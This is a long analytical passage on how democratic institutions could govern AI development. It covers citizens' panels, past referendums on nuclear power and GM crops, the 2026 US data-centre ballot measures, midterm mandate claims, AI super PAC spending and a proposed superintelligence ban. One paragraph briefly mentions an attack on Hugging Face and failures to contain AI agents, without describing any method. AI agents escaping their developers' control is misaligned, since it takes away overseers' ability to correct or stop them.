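A panel's sponsor can decide a good deal before the panel meets. In the lowest form of public involvement that Ovadya and colleagues describe, the sponsor chooses when to consult and writes the question. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways for the public to influence how AI behaves. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberative method, objects that the programme assumed such systems should exist and that its results had no bearing on which models OpenAI released. A panel asked how a superintelligent system should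 treat its users cannot easily reply that nobody should build one. Sullivan's narrow question also limited what the Cambridge board could say, but an elected council had asked for the review and the universities played no part in choosing the members.

The selection process can skew a panel even when nobody intends it. If half the population is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Matching the volunteers to the population by age and education may not correct this. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking volunteers for their opinion of AI and balancing the panel on that too.

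Chance can also sway the result of a small panel. Suppose 45 per cent of the public would support a ban after full discussion. Among 60 people drawn at random, the number of supporters would average 27, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.9. A majority of the panel, 31 or more, would back the ban about 18 per cent of the time. If a recommendation required two-thirds, or 40 votes, the panel would make one less than once in a thousand times. A bare majority on a small panel is therefore weak evidence of what the country would think, and a legislature should ask how large the majority was. The calculation understates how much results can vary, because it treats votes as independent when people who deliberate together influence one another.

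The briefing matters more for AI than for most subjects, because participants depend on it for almost everything they know about the subject. The Odyssean Institute argues that some of the principles from Anthropic's exercise, such as "AI should be more convenient", are signs that the organisers had not explained the task or the limits of language models. A briefing written by an AI company, or by a group campaigning for a ban, would do more damage because participants might not notice the slant. Organisers can guard against this by letting each side choose some of the witnesses and reply to the other in public, as the Cambridge board did. This needs funding, so that a side without a communications department can prepare as well as the other. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a panel binding power while its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, since that would only commit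 everyone to a bad decision.

Even a well-run panel may achieve little. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of 150 French citizens, drawn by lot to discuss climate change, would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. He then rejected some, and his government weakened others. In 2021 the members met again and graded the result 3.3 out of 10. Macron was entitled to reject proposals, since he had been elected and the members had not, but he should not have promised to pass them all on unfiltered. A legislature that sets up a panel on AI can avoid this problem by promising only to publish the recommendations in full, hold a recorded vote on them by a fixed date, and give reasons for any it rejects.

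## How direct votes have decided on dangerous technologies

In some countries a referendum can stop a technology outright, whereas a citizens' panel can only advise. In 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of 30,068 not to open their country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built. Sweden, Italy and Switzerland have since held referendums on nuclear power, and the Swiss have also voted on genetically modified crops. No country appears to have held a referendum on limiting AI development. The closest equivalents are local American votes in November 2026 on data centres, the buildings of computers where companies train and run AI models.

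### The main referendums

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Approve a law allowing nuclear power, starting with the Zwentendorf plant? | 64% | No, 50.47% | Binding | Parliament banned nuclear power that December and made the ban constitutional in 1999. It still applies. |
| Sweden, 23 March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power? | 76% | Line 1 18.9%, Line 2 39.1%, Line 3 38.7%, blank 3.3% | Advisory | Parliament set a 2010 deadline and later dropped it. Six reactors still run. |
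| Italy, 8–9 November 1987 | Repeal three rules that helped the state expand nuclear power? | 65% | Yes, 72–81% | Binding if more than half the electorate votes | Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. |
| Switzerland, 23 September 1990 | (a) Allow no new nuclear plants for ten years? (b) Phase out nuclear power? | 40% | (a) Yes, 54.5%; (b) No, 52.9% | Binding | The moratorium ended in 2000, and voters refused a new one in 2003. |
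| Switzerland, 27 November 2005 | Keep genetically modified crops and animals out of farming for five years? | 42% | Yes, 55.7% | Binding | Parliament has extended the moratorium several times, most recently to the end of 2030. |
| Italy, 12–13 June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new nuclear plants? | 55% | Yes, 94% | Binding if more than half the electorate votes | The government gave up its plans. In 2025 a later government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. |
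| Switzerland, 21 May 2017 | Approve an energy law that, among other things, bans new nuclear plants? | 43% | Yes, 58.2% | Binding | The ban took effect in 2018. In 2025 the government asked parliament to lift it. |

According to the conservation group Naturschutzbund, the Austrian government called the vote under pressure from protesters and assumed that the public would clearly approve. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then hinted that he would resign if the vote went against him, which gave his opponents a reason to vote No even if they supported nuclear power. The plant would have opened if 15,035 No voters had voted Yes, so Kreisky's hint may have decided the result. He accepted the result, stayed in office and won the next election.

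Austria's nuclear debate continued after the vote, as supporters kept trying to revive the plant until the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Forum Politische Bildung's *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (1998), a civic-education text, therefore simplifies a little when it describes the vote as the debate's surprising end. Still, the result has held for 48 years on a majority of less than one per cent. A referendum result can evidently last without a large margin if the losers respect it and later events do not help their case.

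Sweden's vote produced a less stable result, largely because of the options on the ballot. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Swedish parties agreed to consult the public and wrote three "lines" to choose from. All three promised to phase out nuclear power, so voters who wanted to keep it permanently had no option. Lines 1 and 2, which shared most of their text, would first let the country double its working reactors from six to twelve, while Line 3 would close the existing six within ten years. No line won a majority. Parliament then chose 2010 as the closing date for all twelve, based on how long it expected a reactor to last. The phase-out was easy to agree on because a later generation of politicians would have to carry it out. By 2010 only two reactors had closed, and that year parliament voted to let companies replace the others. Since 2024 companies have also been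 free to add more.

Italy's 1987 referendum questions on nuclear power concerned the state's power to choose sites when regions failed to, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the national electricity company's involvement in reactors abroad. None was about closing a plant. The vote came eighteen months after Chernobyl, and politicians took it as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole. They based this on the campaign rather than the wording of the questions, and they were probably right about what voters meant, since the campaign had been about little else.

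Repeated votes have let the Swiss choose between specific restrictions on nuclear power. In 1990 they accepted a ten-year moratorium on new plants and rejected a phase-out on the same day. In 2016 they rejected an early closing date for existing plants, and six months later they approved a law against building new ones. They also chose a narrower restriction on genetic engineering. In 1998 two-thirds of them voted against an initiative to ban genetically modified animals and any release of modified organisms, after the drug industry and many scientists warned that it would damage research. In 2005 a majority in every canton accepted a moratorium that applied to farming but not to research.

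The Swiss moratorium on nuclear plants ended on schedule, but the one on genetically modified crops, meant to last five years, will have lasted twenty-five if parliament lets it end in 2030. Voters could therefore infer little from an expiry date about how long an AI pause would last, unless the law also required a new referendum to extend it.

### Choices in designing a vote

Legislators who plan a referendum have to decide whether the result will bind them. An advisory vote leaves them free to work out the details or ignore the result, as they could when several American states voted for a nuclear weapons freeze in 1982. A binding vote works best on a finished law, because otherwise someone has to write the rules after the vote. Austria's constitution provides for binding votes on finished laws. A majority of the lower house can send a law to the voters, as Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*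 explains, and a third of the members of either house can demand a vote on an amendment to part of the constitution. The rule for amendments would suit AI quite well, since it lets a minority of legislators call a public vote without letting them decide the outcome.

When a vote offers more than two options, the most widely acceptable one can come last. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want to license AI developers, 32 per cent want a permanent ban and 28 per cent want a pause, and everyone in the first two groups ranks the pause second. With one vote each, the licence wins and the pause comes third. Yet head-to-head, the pause would beat the licence by 60 to 40 and the ban by 68 to 32. Switzerland deals with part of this problem by letting people approve both a citizens' proposal and parliament's alternative, then say which they prefer if both pass. Ranking the options would also work, though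 it makes the ballot paper harder to explain.

The size of the required majority matters less than which side needs it. Austrians voted on whether to permit nuclear power, so a tie would have kept the plant closed, whereas a tie on whether to forbid it would have let the plant open. A 60 per cent threshold would have made nuclear power harder to permit under the first question and harder to forbid under the second. Every Swiss restriction in the table would have fallen short of 60 per cent. Changes to the Swiss constitution need a majority of cantons as well as of voters, which protects small cantons but has no obvious connection with how dangerous a technology is.

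Italy's turnout rule has a worse effect, because it rewards opponents for staying at home. If 45 per cent of the electorate supports a restriction, 35 per cent opposes it and the rest never vote, the opponents will lose if they turn out. If they stay at home, turnout is only 45 per cent and the restriction fails. Many Italian supporters of nuclear power apparently tried this in 2011, which helps explain the 94 per cent vote against it. The boycott failed, perhaps because the ballot also included popular questions about water companies and the prime minister's legal privileges.

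That vote took place three months after the Fukushima accident. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi had suspended his nuclear programme and admitted he hoped to avoid a vote while people were frightened, but Italy's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead. He had a point about fear, but the accident was also evidence that gave people who had trusted the industry's assurances good reason to reconsider. A law could allow for both the fear and the evidence by suspending the dangerous activity at once and holding the vote a year later. For AI, this would help only if people were still able to vote after the first serious accident.

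Campaign spending is hard to limit in the United States, where the Supreme Court has protected corporate spending on ballot measures since 1978. In California in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a measure that let them avoid treating drivers as employees, and won with 59 per cent of the vote. Britain capped spending by each official campaign at £7 million in its 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. American states can still require campaigns to disclose their donors promptly, and could pay for a booklet in which each side makes its case.

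Officials can also prevent a vote or change what it is about. In April 2026 Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed several petitions that had failed to reach the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. The council of Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

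Finally, the law should state when the result can be reconsidered. A vote settles little if a simple majority of legislators can undo it the next year, but a result that nobody can undo binds future voters. One Kansas data-centre ban lasts ten years and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ten years seems too long for a restriction on AI models because compute thresholds become outdated quickly. A better rule would let the legislature tighten or adjust the limit by itself but require a second referendum to abolish it.

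### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts go as high as 47, presumably because trackers differ over what to include. Ohio had 21 of the 41, according to Ballotpedia figures in The Standard's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), and most of the rest were in Maine, Illinois and Kansas. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, reports an average margin of 49 percentage points and notes that both conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal Alhambra, California, voted to prohibit data centres.

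Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes every one of the 40 as either a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. The measures were more varied than that. In the full Ohio list in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), eleven of the 21 prohibit data centres. Seven of those apply only above 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. The other Ohio measures included these:

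- Wilmington reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres, in four separate votes.
- Grove City will hold a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.
- Perry will make developers who want tax incentives post a bond to back their promises about jobs and revenue.
- Monroeville voted against allowing data centres, but only in an advisory question.

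Most of the eight Maine towns with a measure on the ballot were considering temporary pauses, and five Illinois townships asked voters non-binding questions, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). So although 40 results favoured limits, not all of them imposed binding restrictions.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a company was already building a large data centre. Residents had proposed requiring public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. This was much milder than a ban, but about three-quarters of voters rejected it. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against it, and a councillor said that the developer might have removed its land, and its taxes, from the town if the measure had passed. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure,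 also blamed the official wording. He told The Straits Times that after reading it, "even I would’ve voted no" (*Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, 2026).

Elsewhere, the side with more money seems to have lost. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group benefits from a high figure, but the results suggest that advertising cannot easily persuade people to accept a building they expect to live next to.

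The votes will probably do little to slow AI development soon. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. An analyst quoted by The Standard expects developers to relocate projects more often than cancel them, and capacity under construction across the country grew by 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. According to National Law Review, existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less new competition. If so, the restrictions could help the companies that have already built most. A statewide rule would be harder to avoid, and the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants one on the 2027 ballot. The proposal would amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

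### Whether people were voting on AI

People oppose data centres for many reasons, although campaigners for an AI pause would like to count these results as votes for their cause. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports that activists' objections ranged from electricity prices, noise and the loss of farmland to the possibility that AI will replace workers or kill everyone. WVXU's reporter, Isabel Nissley, explained the Ohio results mainly by the cost of electricity. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general.

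Surveys give mixed evidence about the motives. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent of respondents opposed a local AI data centre, and 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant. Asked why, half of those who opposed data centres mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the quality of local life. Far fewer mentioned concern about AI itself.

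*Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) reports that, among 6,872 registered voters surveyed by the consultancy Milltown Partners, attitudes to AI and to large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a person who distrusts technology companies will be quicker to believe that one of them will raise the electricity bill, and will then give the bill as the reason. That person would vote against the building without any opinion on how capable a model should be allowed to become.

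Electricity prices may not be the main reason people oppose data centres either. In a Harvard and MIT poll, two-thirds of respondents expected a data centre to raise prices, but Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that opposition depended more on how they thought it would change their community, which is still a local objection.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer 2026. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent and views of AI's effect on the country barely moved, so a change in how people see AI cannot explain the rise. Heavy AI users were much more optimistic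 about AI than people who never used it, yet 60 per cent of heavy users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64 per cent of non-users.

The measures' provisions also count against reading them as votes on AI development. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that streams films and one that trains a frontier model, and it does not affect a training run in the next county. None of the Ohio measures mentions what a model can do. Italian politicians in 1987 could treat a vote about sites and subsidies as a vote on nuclear power because Italians had spent months arguing about Chernobyl, whereas people in Ohio argued mostly about electricity, water and land.

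The votes are good evidence that large majorities in both conservative and liberal towns will vote against the AI industry when a specific burden falls on them, even if officials and companies promise jobs and tax revenue. This partly answers the doubt about whether people who tell pollsters they want limits would act on that view. The votes don't show whether people would support a limit whose benefit they can't see, such as the prevention of a catastrophe. The congressional elections held the same day raise the separate question of what the winners may now do.

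### A referendum on superintelligence

The US Constitution does not provide for a national referendum, so Congress could at most arrange an advisory one. About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, and in Switzerland 100,000 signatures force a vote on a constitutional amendment. Voters in some places could therefore legally prohibit superintelligence, whatever the effect elsewhere.

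The best reason to hold a referendum on AI is that elections give voters little chance to decide about it. Someone who wants a ban may still choose a candidate for Congress because of taxes or abortion. A referendum would let that person vote on the ban separately. It would give everyone the equal say that Christiano asks for, and companies would find it harder to lobby several million people in private than a few hundred legislators. People on the losing side may also accept the result more readily, as Kreisky did.

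However, a yes-or-no question leaves out most of what matters. Voters could approve a ban on superintelligence without defining the term, leaving an agency or court to decide what the ban covers. The AI Policy Institute's poll showed that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative, so whoever chose the alternative on the ballot could strongly influence the result. If voters rejected the ban, companies would claim that the public had authorised them to build superintelligence, although people can reject a badly drafted ban without consenting to the risk.

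Most of these objections apply much more to a vote on a slogan than to a vote on a statute. If a legislature had already defined the restriction, held hearings and published the costs, voters could approve or reject the resulting law in a referendum, as the Swiss did with the energy law of 2017. They would still have only those two options, but they could read the law before voting.

Voters can choose caution before an accident happens, though they do not always do so. Austrian voters rejected nuclear power almost five months before Three Mile Island and more than seven years before Chernobyl. Swiss voters restricted genetically modified crops in 2005 although no disaster had occurred, but they had refused much wider limits in 1998. These votes partly answer another objection, that people may be unable to judge the danger of superintelligence because it has never harmed anyone.

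On safety alone, Austria's vote against opening its reactor and Switzerland's vote against genetically modified crops now look more cautious than they needed to be. Austria built a power station at Dürnrohr, near the unused reactor, that burned coal for decades, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that the modified crops then on sale were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones, though Swiss voters also had reasons other than safety, such as protecting the market for their farmers' produce. Supporters of an AI ban who cite these votes should admit that they look overcautious. They can fairly add that Austria could have changed its mind and opened the plant, whereas human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible.

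Voters also have more information than the objection assumes. By November 2026 they had read about the attack on Hugging Face and other failures to contain AI agents. These incidents killed nobody and do not show how likely a catastrophe is, but they are relevant to whether a company that has lost control of one model should have to prove it can control the next before training it. Jurors with no technical training decide comparable questions about negligence after hearing experts from both sides, though they hear evidence for days and most voters would not. A referendum on AI would be more defensible if a citizens' panel first questioned such experts in public and the state sent every voter the panel's findings, including the minority's.

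## What an election result authorises

Democrats won control of Congress on the same day that 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the win partly to anger over data centres. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, said the new House majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), he is one of several members who see the result as a mandate to act against large technology companies.

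Congress has the authority to restrict AI even if nobody mentioned AI in the campaign, because voters elected its members to legislate. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his work. Members who claim a mandate are also claiming that voters have already endorsed limits on AI and that colleagues who disagree should therefore give way. That claim would be useful to them because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes a slowdown, can veto what passes.

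### Why winning is not an endorsement

Presidents have said that because a majority elected them, a majority must want their policies, and Congress should not stand in the way. Robert Dahl's *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) traces this claim back to Andrew Jackson, and to Woodrow Wilson, who developed it into a theory. Dahl replied that votes alone cannot show what voters think about any policy. Before pollsters began to survey the public systematically, a president who claimed to know was guessing. In 1980, after Ronald Reagan won just under 51 per cent of the vote, his running mate announced a mandate for a long list of things. In an exit poll by the *New York Times* and CBS, 38 per cent of Reagan's voters said they chose him because it was time for a change, and only 11 per cent because he was a real conservative.

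Voters have to accept or reject a candidate's promises as a bundle. Suppose a party promises a cap on training runs, a tax cut and a new health programme. Forty per cent of voters dislike all three. The other 60 per cent consists of three equal groups, each of which likes two of the promises and dislikes a different third one. If people vote for the party when they like most of what it offers, it wins by 60 to 40. Yet only two of the groups, or 40 per cent of voters, like any given promise, so the party wins even though 60 per cent of voters oppose each of its three promises. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

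The example assumes that voters care equally about all three promises. If hardly anyone cares about the cap, the result is even weaker evidence about it, since the party could have promised the opposite and won by about the same margin. A congressional election is harder to interpret than the presidential ones Dahl discussed, because it consists of hundreds of separate contests with different candidates, and only about a third of the Senate is up for election. Trump can also claim his own mandate from 2024, and the Constitution has no rule for which claim should prevail.

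### What would make the claim stronger

A claim to a mandate is more credible if the winners made a specific pledge, their opponents openly took the other side, and voters gave the same answer more than once. British politics came close to this in 1910. The House of Lords had rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes, and the Liberal government called an election over it. The Liberals lost their majority but kept office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords let the budget through. When the government then tried to limit the Lords' veto, it had to hold a second election that December. The result was almost identical, and the Lords gave way in 1911. But the Irish members supported the Liberals largely to get home rule, so the elections did not entirely separate the dispute over the Lords from other issues.

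The American midterms met these conditions only in some races. The clearest pledge came from Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect for Michigan, who called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). He also called AI the most important issue of the election. Other winners made different promises. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, wants a moratorium on building data centres. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, campaigned for online protections for children and phone-free schools, so her supporters did not endorse El-Sayed's ban by voting for her.

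As the backlash against data centres grew, Republicans such as Governor Greg Abbott of Texas turned against them too, which often left voters with less of a choice between positions. The election was also the first national one in which AI featured much, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

### What voters told the pollsters

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose a data centre in their own community. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll said AI will harm society more than it will help.

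The 56 per cent who chose "crucial" or "major" were soon treated as evidence about AI in general. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* describes them as voters influenced by "AI and data centers", whereas Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses the phrase "AI data centers". The difference matters because many objections to data centres are local. The large American networks have also long shared their exit-poll interviews, so CBS's report that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters may not independently confirm the result.

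Few voters named AI as their top issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found 1 per cent of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. In an NBC poll before the election, 3 per cent thought AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. In CNN's exit poll, as reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 per cent named the economy as their top concern, 32 per cent democracy, 14 per cent immigration, 8 per cent health care, 4 per cent foreign policy and 3 per cent crime. Those shares add up to 100, so either AI was not on the list or almost nobody chose it.

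Both sets of figures can be right. Voters can name only one top issue but any number of major factors, so someone who voted because of petrol prices might agree, when asked, that data centres mattered too. A better test is whether people crossed party lines over the issue. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). For most of them, the issue evidently did not matter enough to change their vote.

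Although Buchanan's respondents had not voted to get a crackdown on AI, they seem willing to accept one. When he asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Three readings of the result

Those who see a mandate to restrict AI can cite a survey of 1,000 adults in August. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 48 per cent of people opposed to data centres intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House, and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Trump had praised data centres loudly, which gave people who disliked him a reason to dislike data centres too. Opposition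 to data centres may therefore be as much a result of how people planned to vote as a cause of it.

If the issue won seats, Democrats who campaigned on it should have done better than those who did not. Reason cites an analysis of campaign advertising that found the opposite. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so attacking the centres no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue. The finding weakens the claim that the issue decided the election, but it doesn't show that the issue hurt any candidate.

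On the second reading, people voted against the governing party. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election "a referendum on Trump and his economy" and dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". His group is friendly to the industry, but a good deal of evidence supports him. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. In CNN's exit poll, 62 per cent of voters disapproved of Trump, while NBC found only 43 per cent had a favourable view of the Democrats. CBS News (2026) concludes that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party two years later. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but split over which issues matter most.

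The third reading is about local costs. In Ohio, environmental campaigners say that Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown partly because he had voted for tax breaks for data-centre developers. Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist on energy, thinks data centres became part of the argument about affordability through energy prices, though they were not the most important issue. Reason goes further and calls electricity prices voters' main worry about data centres. The August survey gives this only limited support. When respondents explained their views of data centres in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 per cent the cost of utilities.

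Discontent with Trump and the economy probably explains most of the result, and data centres may have added to that discontent where people blamed them for rising bills. Texas fits this account, since Abbott lost despite having announced a halt to new data-centre permits. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safety, thinks a stronger and earlier stand might have helped Abbott, but given the size of the defeat he would not say it could have saved him.

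### Two networks and their win rates

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and NDTV Profit describe the donors, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains what each network wants.

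| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws |
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
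| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Leading the Future looks far more successful, though two of its races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported these figures. But it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning anyway, and the other eight had an even chance. The expected number of winners would be

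40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42,

one more than it got. These chances are invented, but they show that a win rate of 85 per cent is compatible with having had no effect at all. Sledge found that, a few days before the election, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a count by *Fortune* that Stan cites.

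A win is also weak evidence of what voters want on AI if the winner does not share the network's aims. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida after publicly backing state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, wants "federal guardrails". Curi notes that both networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. Most voters who saw them therefore had no reason to think they were choosing between two AI policies.

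### Manhattan and South Carolina

The networks' most expensive race was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI companies. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. Bores's supporters in the AI industry outspent his opponents in the industry by nearly two to one, although Miller and colleagues write that Big Tech's money "buried" him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against AI regulation.

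Bores's defeat helped his cause. He told The Intercept that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI". After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later said he would give no more.

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom Andrews nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right, but Republicans also lost nearly every statewide race in Texas, where Abbott had changed sides on data centres. Blaming the issue for Graham's defeat would require evidence that she did worse than similar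 Republicans who were not associated with data centres.

### Whether the money creates another minority rule

Someone who objects to a few companies deciding how to develop AI may object to this spending for the same reason. The donors come from the industry that a law would regulate, and they can affect which candidates voters hear about, especially in primaries, where fewer people vote. Although there is money on both sides, NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI", so a voter who wants the technology stopped might find that neither represents them.

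Secrecy makes this worse. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of the money went to elections, though such a gift may free other donors' money for campaigning.

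The simplest reply is that voters can ignore the spending. Elon Musk, who spent far more than either network, put about $224 million into supporting Republicans in Texas. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A company that pays for an advertisement still has to persuade people, whereas one that builds a dangerous system imposes the risk on everyone, so the midterms were not minority rule in the way a pivotal act would be.

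This reply applies only to spending meant to win votes. A donor who supports a safe incumbent is more likely to want access after the election. That access is more useful to opponents of legislation, because they need to stop a bill at only one of several stages. Spending can also frighten legislators without defeating any of them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" them out of supporting AI safety. If this worked, some bills would never have been introduced, and a count of election wins and losses would not show that.

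A second reply is that Public First balances Leading the Future. It may do so on questions that divide them, such as whether federal law should override state law, but it cannot represent people whom both sides of the industry ignore. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from labour unions, partly fills that gap. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost his seat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Prompt disclosure of donors would help voters whichever side they favour, but it would not meet Christiano's standard, because people with equal votes can still have very unequal influence over what they vote on.

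### When legislators fear losing their seats

One explanation for why Congress has not acted on the polls is that broad support changes nothing until legislators think they could lose their seats by ignoring it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, believes they have reached that point. He expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending.

The electoral risk to incumbents depends on how many people would change their vote over AI. If 1 per cent of voters switch from the incumbent to the challenger, the margin shifts by 2 percentage points, which endangers only incumbents who would otherwise win by less than that. If 5 per cent switch, any margin below 10 points is at risk. On Buchanan's figure of 1 per cent, few members had much to fear from AI alone in 2026. But in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas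 Arnold argued that legislators also pay attention to opinions voters do not yet hold strongly, because a challenger might make voters care about them later. This would explain why Abbott changed his position before anyone had voted.

Legislators can respond to a mandate that voters never gave. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Grossback, Peterson and Stimson studied the American elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which many politicians and journalists believed that voters had sent a clear message. Members of Congress changed how they voted for a while, then gradually returned to their earlier patterns. If the same happens with AI, legislators who support a restriction may have only a few months when their colleagues are unusually willing to listen.

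A small group of voters who care only about AI can arguably be justified in frightening legislators into acting, because anyone can join the group and each member has only one vote. If most other voters mildly agree with the group, as polls suggest they do about independent safety standards, it is pressing legislators to do what the majority already favours. The justification is weaker for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because support for one is less settled.

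Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose industry-backed candidates. If candidates then promise a specific limit and their opponents argue against it, the result will be much better evidence of what voters want than the midterms were.

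## How to write the law, and what may be done before it passes

Members of Congress who see the midterms as a mandate to restrict AI already have a bill to work from. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Neither version has left committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill under the new Democratic majorities. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce it, wants it at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

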